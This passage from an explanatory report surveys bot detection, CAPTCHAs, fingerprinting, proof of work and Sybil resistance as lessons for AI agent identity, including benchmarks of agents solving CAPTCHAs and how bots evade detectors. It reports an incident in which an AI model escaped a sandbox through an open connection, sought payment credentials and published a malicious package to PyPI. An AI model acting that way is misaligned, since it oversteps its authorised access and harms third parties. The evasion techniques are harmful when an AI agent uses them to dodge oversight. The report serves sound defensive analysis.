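# Lessons from bot detection and Sybil resistance for AI agent identity

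## What would it mean for agents to defeat an identity scheme?

Bot detection means telling a website's human visitors from its automated ones, and Sybil resistance means stopping one party from posing as many. Websites have needed both for more than twenty years because much of what they offer, such as an email account, a vote in a poll or a place in a ticket queue, is free or cheap on the assumption that each taker is one person. Anyone who can claim thousands of these can make money from the surplus. The best-known defence is the CAPTCHA (the term dates from 2000), an automated test, such as reading distorted letters, that should be easy for people and hard for software.

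Automated visitors now make up a large share of web traffic, though nobody knows exactly how large. Needham and Craig (2025), in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases*, put bots at about 23% of requests to the BBC's website but note that inaccurate identification makes the scale hard to judge. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft circulated at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, cites about 35% for Wikimedia and over 50% in figures from Cloudflare, which sells bot detection. Some of these visitors are AI agents, which, unlike older bots, can carry out a loosely worded instruction through the same pages people use.

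### Agents, operators and principals

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or posting. Its operator is the company or person that runs it. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that can be held accountable for it. If a traveller tells a commercial assistant to book a flight, the traveller is the principal and the company running the assistant is the operator. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer is both the principal and the operator.

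An agent-identity scheme lets others check which agent, operator or principal they are dealing with. The need is clearest after something goes wrong. Investigators then have to work out which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

Two papers set out the idea in general form. One of them, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, an instance being roughly one user's session with it. The ID holds a unique identifier and attributes such as the system's documentation, its certifications, past incidents, and links to any instances that created it or that it created. An aircraft's tail number is similar, since it leads to that aircraft's maintenance history. Anyone who receives the ID should be able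 to check that nobody altered it on the way, that its claimed author issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. The paper proposes only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, with continued access for instances that show no ID.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) placed IDs within a larger set of systems outside the agent, which would attribute actions to someone, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and repair harm. One component, identity binding, ties an agent or its actions to a legal entity (a human or a corporation), much as licence plates and registries tie cars to drivers. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when necessary, such as for a court case.

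Parts of this now exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent identity as moving out of individual applications and into shared cloud infrastructure. The law is less developed. *AI Identity* (2026) found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so "principal" describes a practical role more than a settled legal one. Inside a company, it can be unclear who fills that role, since the employee using an agent, the manager reviewing its actions and the company itself might each bear part of the responsibility.

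### Four questions about a visitor

A company that sells concert tickets online, with a limit of four per customer, may want to know several things about its buyers. It may want to know whether a buyer is a person or software and, if it is software, whose assistant it is and which company runs it. It may want to know whether the buyer is one it has dealt with before, such as the one who disputed a card payment last week. It may also want to know how many buyers there are, since two hundred accounts could belong to two hundred fans or to one reseller.

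Answering one of these questions seldom answers another, though people often confuse them. The site could be certain that all two hundred buyers are software without knowing whether they serve two hundred different fans. It could also recognise a returning visitor every time without knowing who that visitor is.

Bot-management services and Sybil defences address different questions. Bot-management services judge each visit by its network, browser, account and behaviour signals, then admit, challenge or block it. They rely heavily on fingerprints, which are sets of technical traits that distinguish the software behind a connection. Sybil defences guard against the attack that *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) described, in which a single entity presents multiple identities. They include proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account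 in the same system.

| Defence | Person or software? | Which one? | Same one as before? | How many really? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | Main purpose | No | No | Only by adding a cost to each account |
| Bot management | Main purpose | For known bots | In part, through fingerprints and accounts | In part, by grouping similar visits |
| Sybil defences | Some of them | No | Where each person can hold only one identity | Main purpose |
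| Agent IDs | Only for agents that show one | Main purpose | If the identifier lasts | Only if the ID leads to a principal |

The bottom left cell is easy to misread. An ID shows that the visitor presenting it is an agent, but a missing ID does not show that a visitor is a person, because agents can choose not to carry one. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard by which automated visitors sign their web requests with a cryptographic key, reflects this limit. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group covers authenticating the client and giving sites information about its operator. It excludes authenticating the end user behind an agent, tracking the reputation of particular bots, and telling bots that do not take part from visitors that are not bots.

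Sites do not always need all four answers. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) shows how their needs differ. An overloaded site can restrict whoever is sending too many requests, human or not, without knowing who they are. A publisher measuring its readership has to separate people from bots but can leave the bots anonymous. An allow list requires knowing which bot is making the request and implies some link to a real-world identity.

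Nottingham also considers "bot vs. human" an unhelpful binary, and agents strengthen the objection. Meunier (2025) notes in *Web bot auth Glossary* that software driving an ordinary browser blurs the line between human and automated requests. An assistant buying two tickets for a fan is both software and a customer, so the ticket seller can't decide whether to turn it away just from knowing that it is software.

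### Posing as a person, or starting again

An agent can defeat an identity scheme in two ways. It can avoid the scheme by posing as a person, or it can use the scheme, discard each identity once it has a bad record, and return under a new one. The second tactic is usually called whitewashing.

An agent can evade an ID requirement by posing as a person, because the requirement applies only after someone has decided that the visitor is an agent. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that sites could let agents skip CAPTCHAs in exchange for an ID, and could restrict visitors that failed a CAPTCHA-like test or demand an ID from them. In 2025 they described such tests as a possible stopgap and said their effectiveness would depend on whether agents' behaviour stays distinguishable from that of people and other bots. The scheme therefore needs a separate way to tell agents from people, because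 the ID does not provide one. A site could avoid relying on such tests by asking everyone for a credential, but then its human visitors would also bear the burden and the loss of privacy.

An agent can whitewash, or escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity, without disguising itself. It identifies itself correctly each time, but the new identity reveals nothing about its past. This problem is older than AI agents. Ford and Strauss (2008) argued that online accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, and that anonymity is unfairly blamed. A spammer who loses one free email account, for example, can open another. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed how communities respond by making newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomer dues are any burden or loss of privileges that a new identity must bear before others trust it.

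Instance-level IDs are especially easy to replace. In the 2024 proposal, the operator generates a new ID whenever a user opens a new chat. Reloading an old session restores the old ID, or at least a link to it, but Chan and colleagues concede that a user could avoid the link by copying the old session's inputs into a new one by hand. A user can therefore escape a bad record unless the ID is also tied to something harder to replace, such as the operator or the principal. If the operator serves millions of customers, holding the record against it would mostly affect people who did nothing wrong. That leaves the principal, and Chan and colleagues give preventing Sybil-like attacks as one reason for platforms to require identity binding. Their example is a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music synthetically and creating fake accounts to stream it.

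Attackers can also forge or steal IDs, and owners can lend them out. The misconduct then goes on someone else's record, which gives that person a reason to guard the ID or report its loss. When a whitewasher discards an ID, nobody has that reason, because nobody wants the ID.

Progress in AI helps with both routes. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) singles out two trends that make online deception easier. AI systems are becoming harder to distinguish from people, which helps an agent pose as a person. They are also becoming cheaper and more widely available, which helps one party run many identities at once.

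### What a site can ask for

The evidence that a site can demand of a visitor falls into four kinds:

- What the visitor can do. A CAPTCHA of distorted letters is the standard case.
- What the visitor looks like. A bot-management service might compare the browser's fingerprint with those of known automation tools.
- What scarce thing the visitor spends or holds. Many sites want a phone number that can receive a code.
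- Who answers for the visitor. A bank has to establish the legal identity of its customer before it opens an account.

Adler and colleagues group existing defences in a similar way and find a different weakness in each. Tests of ability and behaviour become less effective as AI improves. Paid subscriptions shut out people with little money and do not stop the most profitable abuse. Phone numbers and email addresses are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to two people. Identity document checks collect more about a person than a site usually needs, and AI-generated images can now fool some of them.

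The kinds also overlap. A solver service is a business that passes CAPTCHAs for customers, using paid workers, software or both. Once such a service will pass a test for a fraction of a cent, a correct answer shows that somebody was willing to pay, but it is only weak evidence of what the visitor can do.

### Defeat as a matter of cost

For this reason it makes little sense to call a defence defeated as soon as someone gets past it. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought from the solver services of the day and proposed judging a CAPTCHA by comparing the market price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. Their worked example is email spam. At $1 per 1,000 solutions, the CAPTCHA on a new email account costs a spammer a tenth of a cent. If each message brings in about $0.00001, the account has to send about 100 messages before it has paid for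 itself:

break-even point = cost of one identity ÷ earnings per abusive act = $0.001 ÷ $0.00001 = 100

A provider that closes such accounts after 50 messages makes the spammer lose money on each one, even though the spammer got past every CAPTCHA. Motoyama and colleagues warn that the earnings figure comes from a single study of a somewhat different kind of spam, so the 100 is only an illustration. More broadly, they found that CAPTCHAs did not prevent automated access on a large scale, but did limit it to attackers efficient enough to absorb the cost. CAPTCHAs also gave sites a cheap first barrier before more expensive checks.

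*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven solver services whose prices today range from $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 solves. Using the old earnings figure, the break-even point would be between 10 and 500 messages.

The same arithmetic applies to agent IDs. Whitewashing is profitable when a fresh identity earns more before sites catch on than it cost to obtain. Designers can discourage it by making new identities more expensive or by restricting what a new identity may do. Posing as a person is worthwhile when the disguise costs less than the agent would lose by identifying itself, whether through a fee, slower service or refusal.

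Honest newcomers also pay the cost of an identity, so a site cannot keep raising it without driving them away. Attackers also differ in how much they stand to gain. A charge of one dollar per identity would probably stop most comment spam, but it would hardly deter a thief emptying bank accounts or a government running a propaganda campaign that isn't meant to make a profit. Chan and colleagues see some of the strongest reasons to require IDs in large payments, but that is also where attackers can afford to spend the most on evading the requirement.

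## How did CAPTCHAs work, and what beat them?

The CAPTCHA was the first widely used test of whether a visitor is a person. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) set out its theory in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* and acknowledged from the start that the test might not last. One of their examples is an online poll that the news site Slashdot ran in 1999 on the best graduate school for computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. Those two schools each received about 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000.

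### A test built on an unsolved problem

The idea came from cryptography. People trust a cipher when breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem that no one has managed to solve, such as factoring very large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues proposed using problems in artificial intelligence the same way. A computer can easily pick a word, draw it and distort the drawing, and it can mark the answers because it already knows the word. In 2003, people could read the distorted word, but programs mostly could not.

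Their definition has three numbers in it. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a fraction α of people pass it with a probability greater than β.
- Any program that passes it with a probability greater than η could serve as a component of a program that solves a hard AI problem.

"Hard" here means that no existing program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree a solution would be difficult to find. The test's code and data should also be public, so that an attacker has to solve the problem rather than uncover a secret. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation, because either the test goes unbroken and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and AI advances.

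The same definition explains why a CAPTCHA eventually stops working, since it depends on what programs can do at a particular time. Faster computers threaten ciphers too, but a cipher's designer can lengthen the key, which adds very little computation for honest users and enormously more for an attacker. A CAPTCHA's designer can only make the puzzle harder, which makes it harder for people too. Human eyesight and patience limit β, while η rises with every advance in AI. Once the two meet, any distortion that keeps software out also keeps people out. The theory did not predict how soon that would happen.

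### Distorted text, image grids and the checkbox

Software beat the simplest text CAPTCHAs almost at once. Yahoo was using one called EZ-Gimpy, which showed a single distorted English word against a cluttered background. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, Mori and Malik (2003) described a program that read the word correctly 92% of the time. Two years later, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) stated their result in the title *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*. Software still had difficulty finding where one letter stopped and the next began, so designers crowded the letters together.

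That defence lasted until neural networks could read a whole string without first splitting it into characters. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) trained a network to read house numbers in Google's street photographs. They also tested it on the hardest category of distorted text in reCAPTCHA, Google's own CAPTCHA service, and it was 99.8% accurate. This was close to the bargain that von Ahn and colleagues had described, because Google broke its own test while working to improve its maps.

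Image puzzles rested on a different problem, recognising what is in a photograph. Microsoft's Asirra, from 2007, showed twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked the visitor to pick out the cats. Golle (2008), in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, trained a program that classified a single photograph correctly 82.7% of the time. Passing required getting all twelve right:

chance of passing = 0.827¹² ≈ 0.10

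Requiring many correct answers at once therefore turned a fairly good classifier into a poor solver. But one success in ten can be enough for an attacker whose attempts cost almost nothing, unless the site limits how many attempts each visitor gets.

Google introduced its "I'm not a robot" checkbox in 2014. It judged visitors mainly by signals other than the click, and gave a grid of images to those it was unsure about. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016), in *I Am Robot*, automatically solved about 71% of these image challenges, in around 19 seconds each. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, raised this to 100% with an image-recognition model trained for the task. Their program had to solve about as many puzzles as people did before Google let it through. They also found evidence that Google's verdict depended heavily on cookies and browsing history. Google's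 later versions could drop the puzzle and return an invisible risk score.

By this time people were no longer clearly better at the puzzles. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published results for bots. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right between 50% and 84% of the time, depending on the test. Bots took less than a second and reached 99.8% accuracy. The gap was much smaller on reCAPTCHA's image grids, where people were right 81% of the time and bots 85%. The comparison is rough because the bot figures come from separate papers that attacked different versions of the puzzles, but the gap on distorted text is too wide for that to matter.

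### Paying people to pass

Attackers could beat CAPTCHAs without better AI by using solver services, which pay people to answer the tests on a program's behalf. The 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA covers only programs, so these workers pass the test legitimately.

Motoyama and colleagues studied this trade in 2010 as both customers and workers. They sent puzzles from popular websites to eight solver services and recorded the price, speed and accuracy. They also signed up as workers with two of the businesses that recruited solvers. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per 1,000 solutions. Answers usually came back within about 20 seconds, and most services got 10% to 20% of them wrong. Workers earned as little as 50 cents per 1,000 solutions. At that rate, someone who solved a puzzle every ten seconds without a break would make 18 cents an hour.

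Software solvers were already on sale too, but paid workers adapted more easily when a site changed its puzzle. They just read the new instructions, while the software stopped working until somebody rewrote it, so a redesign could suddenly wipe out a programmer's investment.

General-purpose AI models now share that advantage. An attacker can give a model a puzzle it has never seen, along with the instructions meant for people, and ask for the answer. According to *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), commercial solver services have begun to combine such models with human labour.

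### How well do AI agents do?

Since 2025 several groups have measured how often AI agents pass CAPTCHAs unaided. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 interactive puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3% of them, while the best agent, OpenAI's o3 model controlling a browser, solved 40.0%.

Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, did better with an older model, GPT-4o, by giving it more help. Their system, Halligan, converts each puzzle into a simplified description and searches for the best-fitting answer. It solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges (60.7%) across 26 types, without training on any of them. It took a median of 4.5 seconds to work out an answer and 6.3 seconds to enter it, which is within the range for people.

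Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports a smaller test of 2025 models on a live product, with 75 trials on the demonstration page for Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. Roundtable builds systems for proving that a user is human, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Wang and colleagues tested seven models without a browser. They gave the models the images and instructions from 18 types of puzzle and checked their answers. On average, the models were right on the first try 42.3% of the time. GPT-5 did best, at 59.4%.

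Two larger benchmarks appeared in 2026. For *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found 2,095 websites that use CAPTCHAs and assembled 1,000 puzzles, weighting each type by how often an agent browsing the web would probably meet it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.2%, the best result for a general model. *HLL* (Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten families of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on clean pages, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. On pages with distracting material added, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.4%.

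| Test | Puzzles | Model | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | 225, of 20 types | OpenAI o3 | 40.0% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2025 | 2,600, of 26 types | GPT-4o, within Halligan | 60.7% |
| Roundtable, models from 2025 | reCAPTCHA v2, 75 trials in all | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | 18 types, answers only | GPT-5 | 59.4% |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Ten families, cluttered pages | GPT-5.4 | 70.4% |
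| Wu and colleagues, July 2026 | 1,000, of 18 types, weighted | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% |

Each group used different puzzles and rules, so these figures don't form a trend. Publication dates can also mislead, since the 40.2% at the bottom of the table was published in July 2026 but is for a 2025 model. Newer models have superseded every model in the table.

There is hardly any evidence on how well the newest models solve CAPTCHAs. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, but says it is hard to know what to believe. If true, this would be a large improvement on the scores above, though the game doesn't check for other signs of automation as a real site might.

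### Seeing, clicking and keeping up

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the models' scores varied widely by type of puzzle. They got more than 60% right on some tasks that mainly involve recognising something, such as picking out an animal, but less than 20% on six other types, even with instructions written specially for those puzzles. These six included clicking icons in a set order, placing a dot at an exact point and adding up the numbers on dice. The models often described the right spot and then gave coordinates that missed it. The dataset has only about 15 puzzles of each type, so the score for any one type is imprecise, but the pattern held across all seven models.

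Other tests showed the same weaknesses. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on five of the ten families in *HLL*, even on cluttered pages, but only 22% on selecting icons in order and 26% on rearranging a board. Scores fell further when the test also checked the sequence of actions behind the answer. In October 2026, *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still reported that the agents it tested had major difficulty with exact counting, continuous geometry and carrying out steps in order.

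Teoh and colleagues examined Halligan's 1,023 failures and found that 27% were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels off or a count wrong by one. Fewer than 4% came from misunderstanding the task. A modest gain in precision would turn many of the near misses into passes.

A grid turns small error rates on single squares into a high failure rate, as it did for Golle's program in 2008. An agent that judged each square correctly 90% of the time would get all 16 squares of a grid right only 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). *MirrorCAPTCHA* shows this effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed 64% of puzzles made of nine separate pictures but 15% of those that cut one picture into 16 squares. It scored about 70 out of 100 on the 16-square puzzles when Wu and colleagues gave partial credit, which real sites don't do.

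Agents also have trouble with pages that change while they work. Some reCAPTCHA grids replace each picture once the visitor has clicked it. In Roundtable's test, agents often took the new pictures as a sign that they had made a mistake, and undid or repeated their earlier clicks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47% of the static grids, 21% of those that changed, and none of those in which one object was spread over several squares. GPT-5 came last mainly because it reasoned at length, clicked and unclicked the same squares, and ran out of time.

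Some low scores come from the software around the model. Wu and colleagues ran four of their models through a browser tool that treats an image as a single object, so the models could not drag a slider or click a point inside an image. As a result, all four scored zero on six types of puzzle. UI-TARS, a model that controlled the mouse directly, passed 80% of the puzzles in one of those types.

Retries narrow the gap between a mediocre solver and a good one. If a model solves a type of puzzle with probability p and the site allows k attempts, then, treating the attempts as independent,

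chance of passing at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves 40% of CAPTCHAs passes within three attempts 78% of the time, and one that solves 60% does so 94% of the time. A site that allows unlimited attempts in effect lets mediocre solvers in.

Attackers also don't have to rely on a general model. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on 370,000 synthetic puzzles, and it scored 49.6% overall, nine points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It solved 45% of the 16-square grids, three times Gemini's rate. Plesner and colleagues had reached 100% two years earlier with training aimed only at reCAPTCHA v2. The benchmark scores therefore measure what an agent can do by itself, and a determined operator can do more by backing the agent with a specialised solver or a paid worker.

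### Cost and delay

Defenders reply that a CAPTCHA can be useful even if it can be broken. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents puzzles that people solved 98.8% of the time and that kept out every agent tested. It also argues that the economics favour the site even when a few agents get through. The site can limit attempts, while the attacker pays for each attempt and every step the agent takes.

The cost estimates in *COGNITION* give this some support. With GPT-5, the expected cost per success was under 10 cents for the easier types of puzzle and 10 to 100 times higher for the hardest. But Wang and colleagues also cite earlier measurements that put a human solution at 0.5 to 2 cents. An attacker can pay a person to solve a puzzle that is expensive for AI, so the price of human labour limits the cost any CAPTCHA can impose. Designers can't raise that limit very far, because the test has to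 stay easy for people, which keeps human solutions cheap.

The hardest puzzles are also rare in practice. Wang and colleagues recommend tasks like clicking icons in order, but Wu and colleagues estimate that these make up less than 0.4% of the CAPTCHAs an agent would meet, while the two kinds of image grid make up about 71%.

CAPTCHAs also inconvenience honest visitors, and some of them leave. An article from United Nations University cites a case in which the share of visitors completing a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after invisible checks replaced its CAPTCHA. One form is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but it shows that a site may be losing sign-ups to a test that costs an attacker only a fraction of a cent to get past.

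An incident that came to light in 2026 shows how much a CAPTCHA can delay a capable agent. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 was asked to break into a fictional company and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The model set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, which required an account.

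Press reports concentrated on the CAPTCHAs. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that they had stumped the model. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) drew on data scientist Colin Fraser's reading of the transcript. In one puzzle, the model had to find the shape that didn't match the others, and it went over the same images for so long that the challenge expired. Fraser said it also spent half an hour on CAPTCHAs for an email address it had already created. He estimated that CAPTCHAs took up about 95% of the transcript.

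They slowed the model but did not stop it. By Anthropic's account, it spent most of the session trying to get its package uploaded, including by signing up for email accounts and looking for a phone number to register them with. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a number, but never got one. It no longer needed one once it found a free, disposable email service that did not require a number and that PyPI had not blocked. With an address from that service, it opened a PyPI account and published three versions of the package, which 15 outside systems installed. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

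## How do bot-management services tell software from people, and how did bots adapt?

Bot-management services judge a visit mainly from information that the visitor's software sends anyway, so an ordinary visitor may never see a test. Ousat and colleagues searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites for four well-known products and found at least one on 35,786. Two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, the Google version that has no puzzle. The real numbers must be higher, because sites usually put these checks on sign-up, login and checkout pages.

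Suppose a fan and a reseller's bot both open the ticket seller's website. The bot-management service checks each visit in stages, starting with the information available before the page loads.

### The address and the connection

The service first sees the visitor's internet address. Home broadband companies and data centres hold different blocks of addresses, and commercial databases record who holds each block and which addresses have recently sent abuse. A request from a data centre looks suspicious because few people browse from one. A service may also admit an obvious bot if its address has a good reputation. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested Cloudflare's free bot protection from a university network. Cloudflare let in simple scraping programs that identified themselves by name, probably because the university's addresses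 had a good reputation.

Bot operators responded by renting home internet addresses. A residential proxy network passes its customers' traffic through devices in other people's homes, often without the householders' knowledge, so the traffic reaches websites from a household's address. IPIDEA, one of the largest networks, enrolled devices through code built into phone and desktop apps, according to *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks* (Paganini, 2026). Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the criminals behind Aisuru, a network of at least 700,000 infected household devices, had begun renting the devices out as proxies after previously using them to knock websites offline. Experts linked the resulting glut of proxies to large-scale data harvesting for AI projects.

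Google, which also sells bot detection, acted against two of these networks in 2026. In January, it and its partners used legal action to take down IPIDEA's web domains and began removing apps that contained its code. Google had seen more than 550 threat groups use the network in one week that month, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. On July 2, Google acted against NetNut with the FBI and the network company Lumen. Google (2026) estimated that NetNut had at least 2 million devices and believed it had cut the supply of devices by millions. It also acknowledged that such gains can be short-lived. After the January action, proxy companies that had lost devices bought capacity from their competitors and resold it. Services may also block householders' own browsing because of traffic that strangers sent through their addresses.

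The next layer is the encrypted connection. Before encryption begins, the visitor's software sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. Programs differ in what they list and in what order. A technique called JA4 condenses the list into a short code, which often identifies the software even if it later gives a false name.

Li, Amin Azad and colleagues (2021) used this kind of evidence in *Good Bot, Bad Bot* to study the bots of 2020. They set up 100 websites that no person had any reason to visit and recorded 26.4 million requests in seven months. Among the visitors whose connections they could fingerprint, 30,233 claimed to be Chrome or Firefox. By the paper's counts, 27,860 of these (92%) were something else, although its headline figure is 86.2%. Most were simple downloading tools. Other bots falsely claimed to be legitimate ones. For example, only 61 of the 2,284 requests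 that claimed to come from Baidu's search crawler were genuine.

A bot can imitate a browser's opening message, or its operator can use a program to control a real browser. Fayolle and colleagues found in tests that Chrome produced the same JA4 codes whether it was controlled by a person or by Selenium, a common automation tool.

### The browser and its contradictions

Each request also carries headers, lines of text that give details such as the browser's name and version. Li and colleagues found 28,627 addresses that kept changing the browser name but always sent the headers in the same order, which suggested that one tool was using many browser names.

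Websites can still identify poorly disguised bots by their headers. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated browsers to the 10,000 most popular websites. 15.2% of the sites blocked Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, when it ran without a visible window, and 7.2% blocked it when it ran with one. Three-quarters of the sites that blocked only the windowless version were reacting to its headers, which name that mode, and the rest used deeper signals.

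Many of those signals come from scripts that run after the page loads and read traits such as screen size, installed fonts and the number of processor cores. Gundelach and colleagues found that 46% of the sites they could scan checked for at least one trait whose only use is to reveal automation, such as a flag that browsers set when a program controls them.

A bot can easily fake any one of these traits, but making them all consistent is harder because real devices come in a limited number of combinations. In late 2023, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues bought traffic from 20 sellers who promised realistic visits, and sent it to a website protected by two commercial detectors (*FP-Inconsistent*, 2024). DataDome caught 55% of the 507,080 requests and BotD caught 47%. Their vendors had advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%.

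Many of the bots reported contradictory details. iPhones at the time came in 12 screen resolutions, but the visitors claiming to be iPhones reported 83. One seller had promised European visitors, and 99.8% of the visitors it sent had European internet addresses, but only 56% had their browser set to a European time zone. Other contradictions appeared across visits, such as the same device reporting different types of processor.

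Rules based on these contradictions caught nearly half of the bot visits that each detector had missed. Adding the rules would have cut the share of bot visits that got past DataDome from 45% to about 23%, and past BotD from 53% to about 29%. The rules did almost as well on requests that Venugopalan and colleagues held back for testing, but those requests came from the same 20 sellers, so a new seller's bots might get past them more often.

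Consistency checks make disguise risky because each trait a bot alters can conflict with another. In the 2026 tests by Fayolle and colleagues, "stealth" settings often made AI agents easier to detect. A bot that runs an ordinary browser on an ordinary computer needs to alter fewer traits.

### Behaviour, history and the score

The service can also record how the visitor types and moves the pointer while using the page. Bot operators responded by simulating human movement. Ousat and colleagues cite two earlier projects that trained programs to move a mouse in ways that reCAPTCHA v3 would accept. One passed 97.4% of the time in a simplified setting. The other passed up to 99.6% of the time after months of training with Google's score as feedback.

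A long history is harder to produce on demand. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, an established Google account and a browser with stored history strongly affected whether reCAPTCHA accepted a visit. The commercial solver services they hired passed the puzzle-based defences every time but averaged only 23% on reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle to solve. Bot operators can respond by building up accounts over time or acquiring aged ones from others. This takes time or money, but once Ousat and colleagues had a trusted account and browser, they found no measurable extra cost per attempt.

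The service then combines the layers into a single risk score. In reCAPTCHA v3, the score runs from 0.0 to 1.0, with higher scores for more trustworthy visits, and the default threshold is 0.5. The website decides how to act on the score. The ticket seller might admit everyone above 0.7, block everyone below 0.3, and send the rest a CAPTCHA or a code by phone.

### Charging visitors in computing time

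Some sites require proof of work, a small calculation that every browser must do before it can enter. The best-known example is Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects adopted to protect their servers from AI companies' crawlers. Anubis's developer, Xe Iaso, explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the calculation takes a while to do but almost no time to check.

Anubis sends the browser a string of characters. The browser adds a number to the string and runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into an unpredictable string of digits. It keeps trying new numbers until the output begins with enough zeros. Each digit has 16 possible values and the default setting requires four zeros, so

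average number of attempts = 16⁴ = 65,536

The site needs only one calculation to check the answer. It then gives the browser a token that lets it in for a week.

The delay falls mostly on people. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) roughly estimates that the calculation takes 130 milliseconds in a web browser and 1.3 milliseconds in a program written for the purpose. Including the time to load and reload the page, a person waits one to five seconds. Requiring a fifth zero would multiply the work by 16, adding about two seconds for a person and 0.02 seconds for a crawler using such a program.

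Security researcher Tavis Ormandy, in *Anubis*, worked out what a crawler would pay to enter every site that used the program. He took its 11,508 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of sites, and measured about 2²¹ (2.1 million) attempts per second on the smallest server that Google rents out free of charge:

11,508 × 65,536 ÷ 2,097,152 ≈ 360 seconds

Six minutes of free computing would therefore buy a week's access to all of them.

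Proof of work began as a defence against spam. In a discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, one commenter noted that it suits spam and password guessing because those attackers have to make enormous numbers of attempts, while an honest user makes only a few. A crawler, however, can do the computation once and use the resulting token to read thousands of pages, while a person who wants to read one page has to do the same computation.

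Some administrators have still reported large drops in crawler traffic after installing Anubis, probably because many crawlers can't run its script. Fayolle and colleagues found that Anubis stopped all three of the simple scrapers they tried but none of the automated browsers. It also stops some harmless bots, including those volunteers use to preserve old websites, as Archiveteam's *Anubis* page explains.

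In September 2026, Iaso's *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* announced an optional calculation that needs a lot of memory as well as processing power. That should make it harder to solve many challenges at once, but a crawler could still spread the work for each token over many pages.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when hostile visits are rare. Suppose that the ticket seller receives 1,000,000 visits and that 1% of them are hostile. Its service catches 90% of the hostile visits and wrongly flags 2% of people. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 hostile visits, along with 19,800 of the 990,000 people:

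share of flags that are right = 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 19,800) ≈ 31%

If the seller blocked everyone flagged, it would turn away more than two customers for each hostile visitor.

The seller can reduce these mistakes by flagging only the most suspicious visits, but then it misses more hostile ones. The second and third rows below show what might happen at two more lenient settings.

| Hostile visits caught | People wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Hostile visits missed |
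|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (90%) | 19,800 (2%) | 31% | 1,000 |
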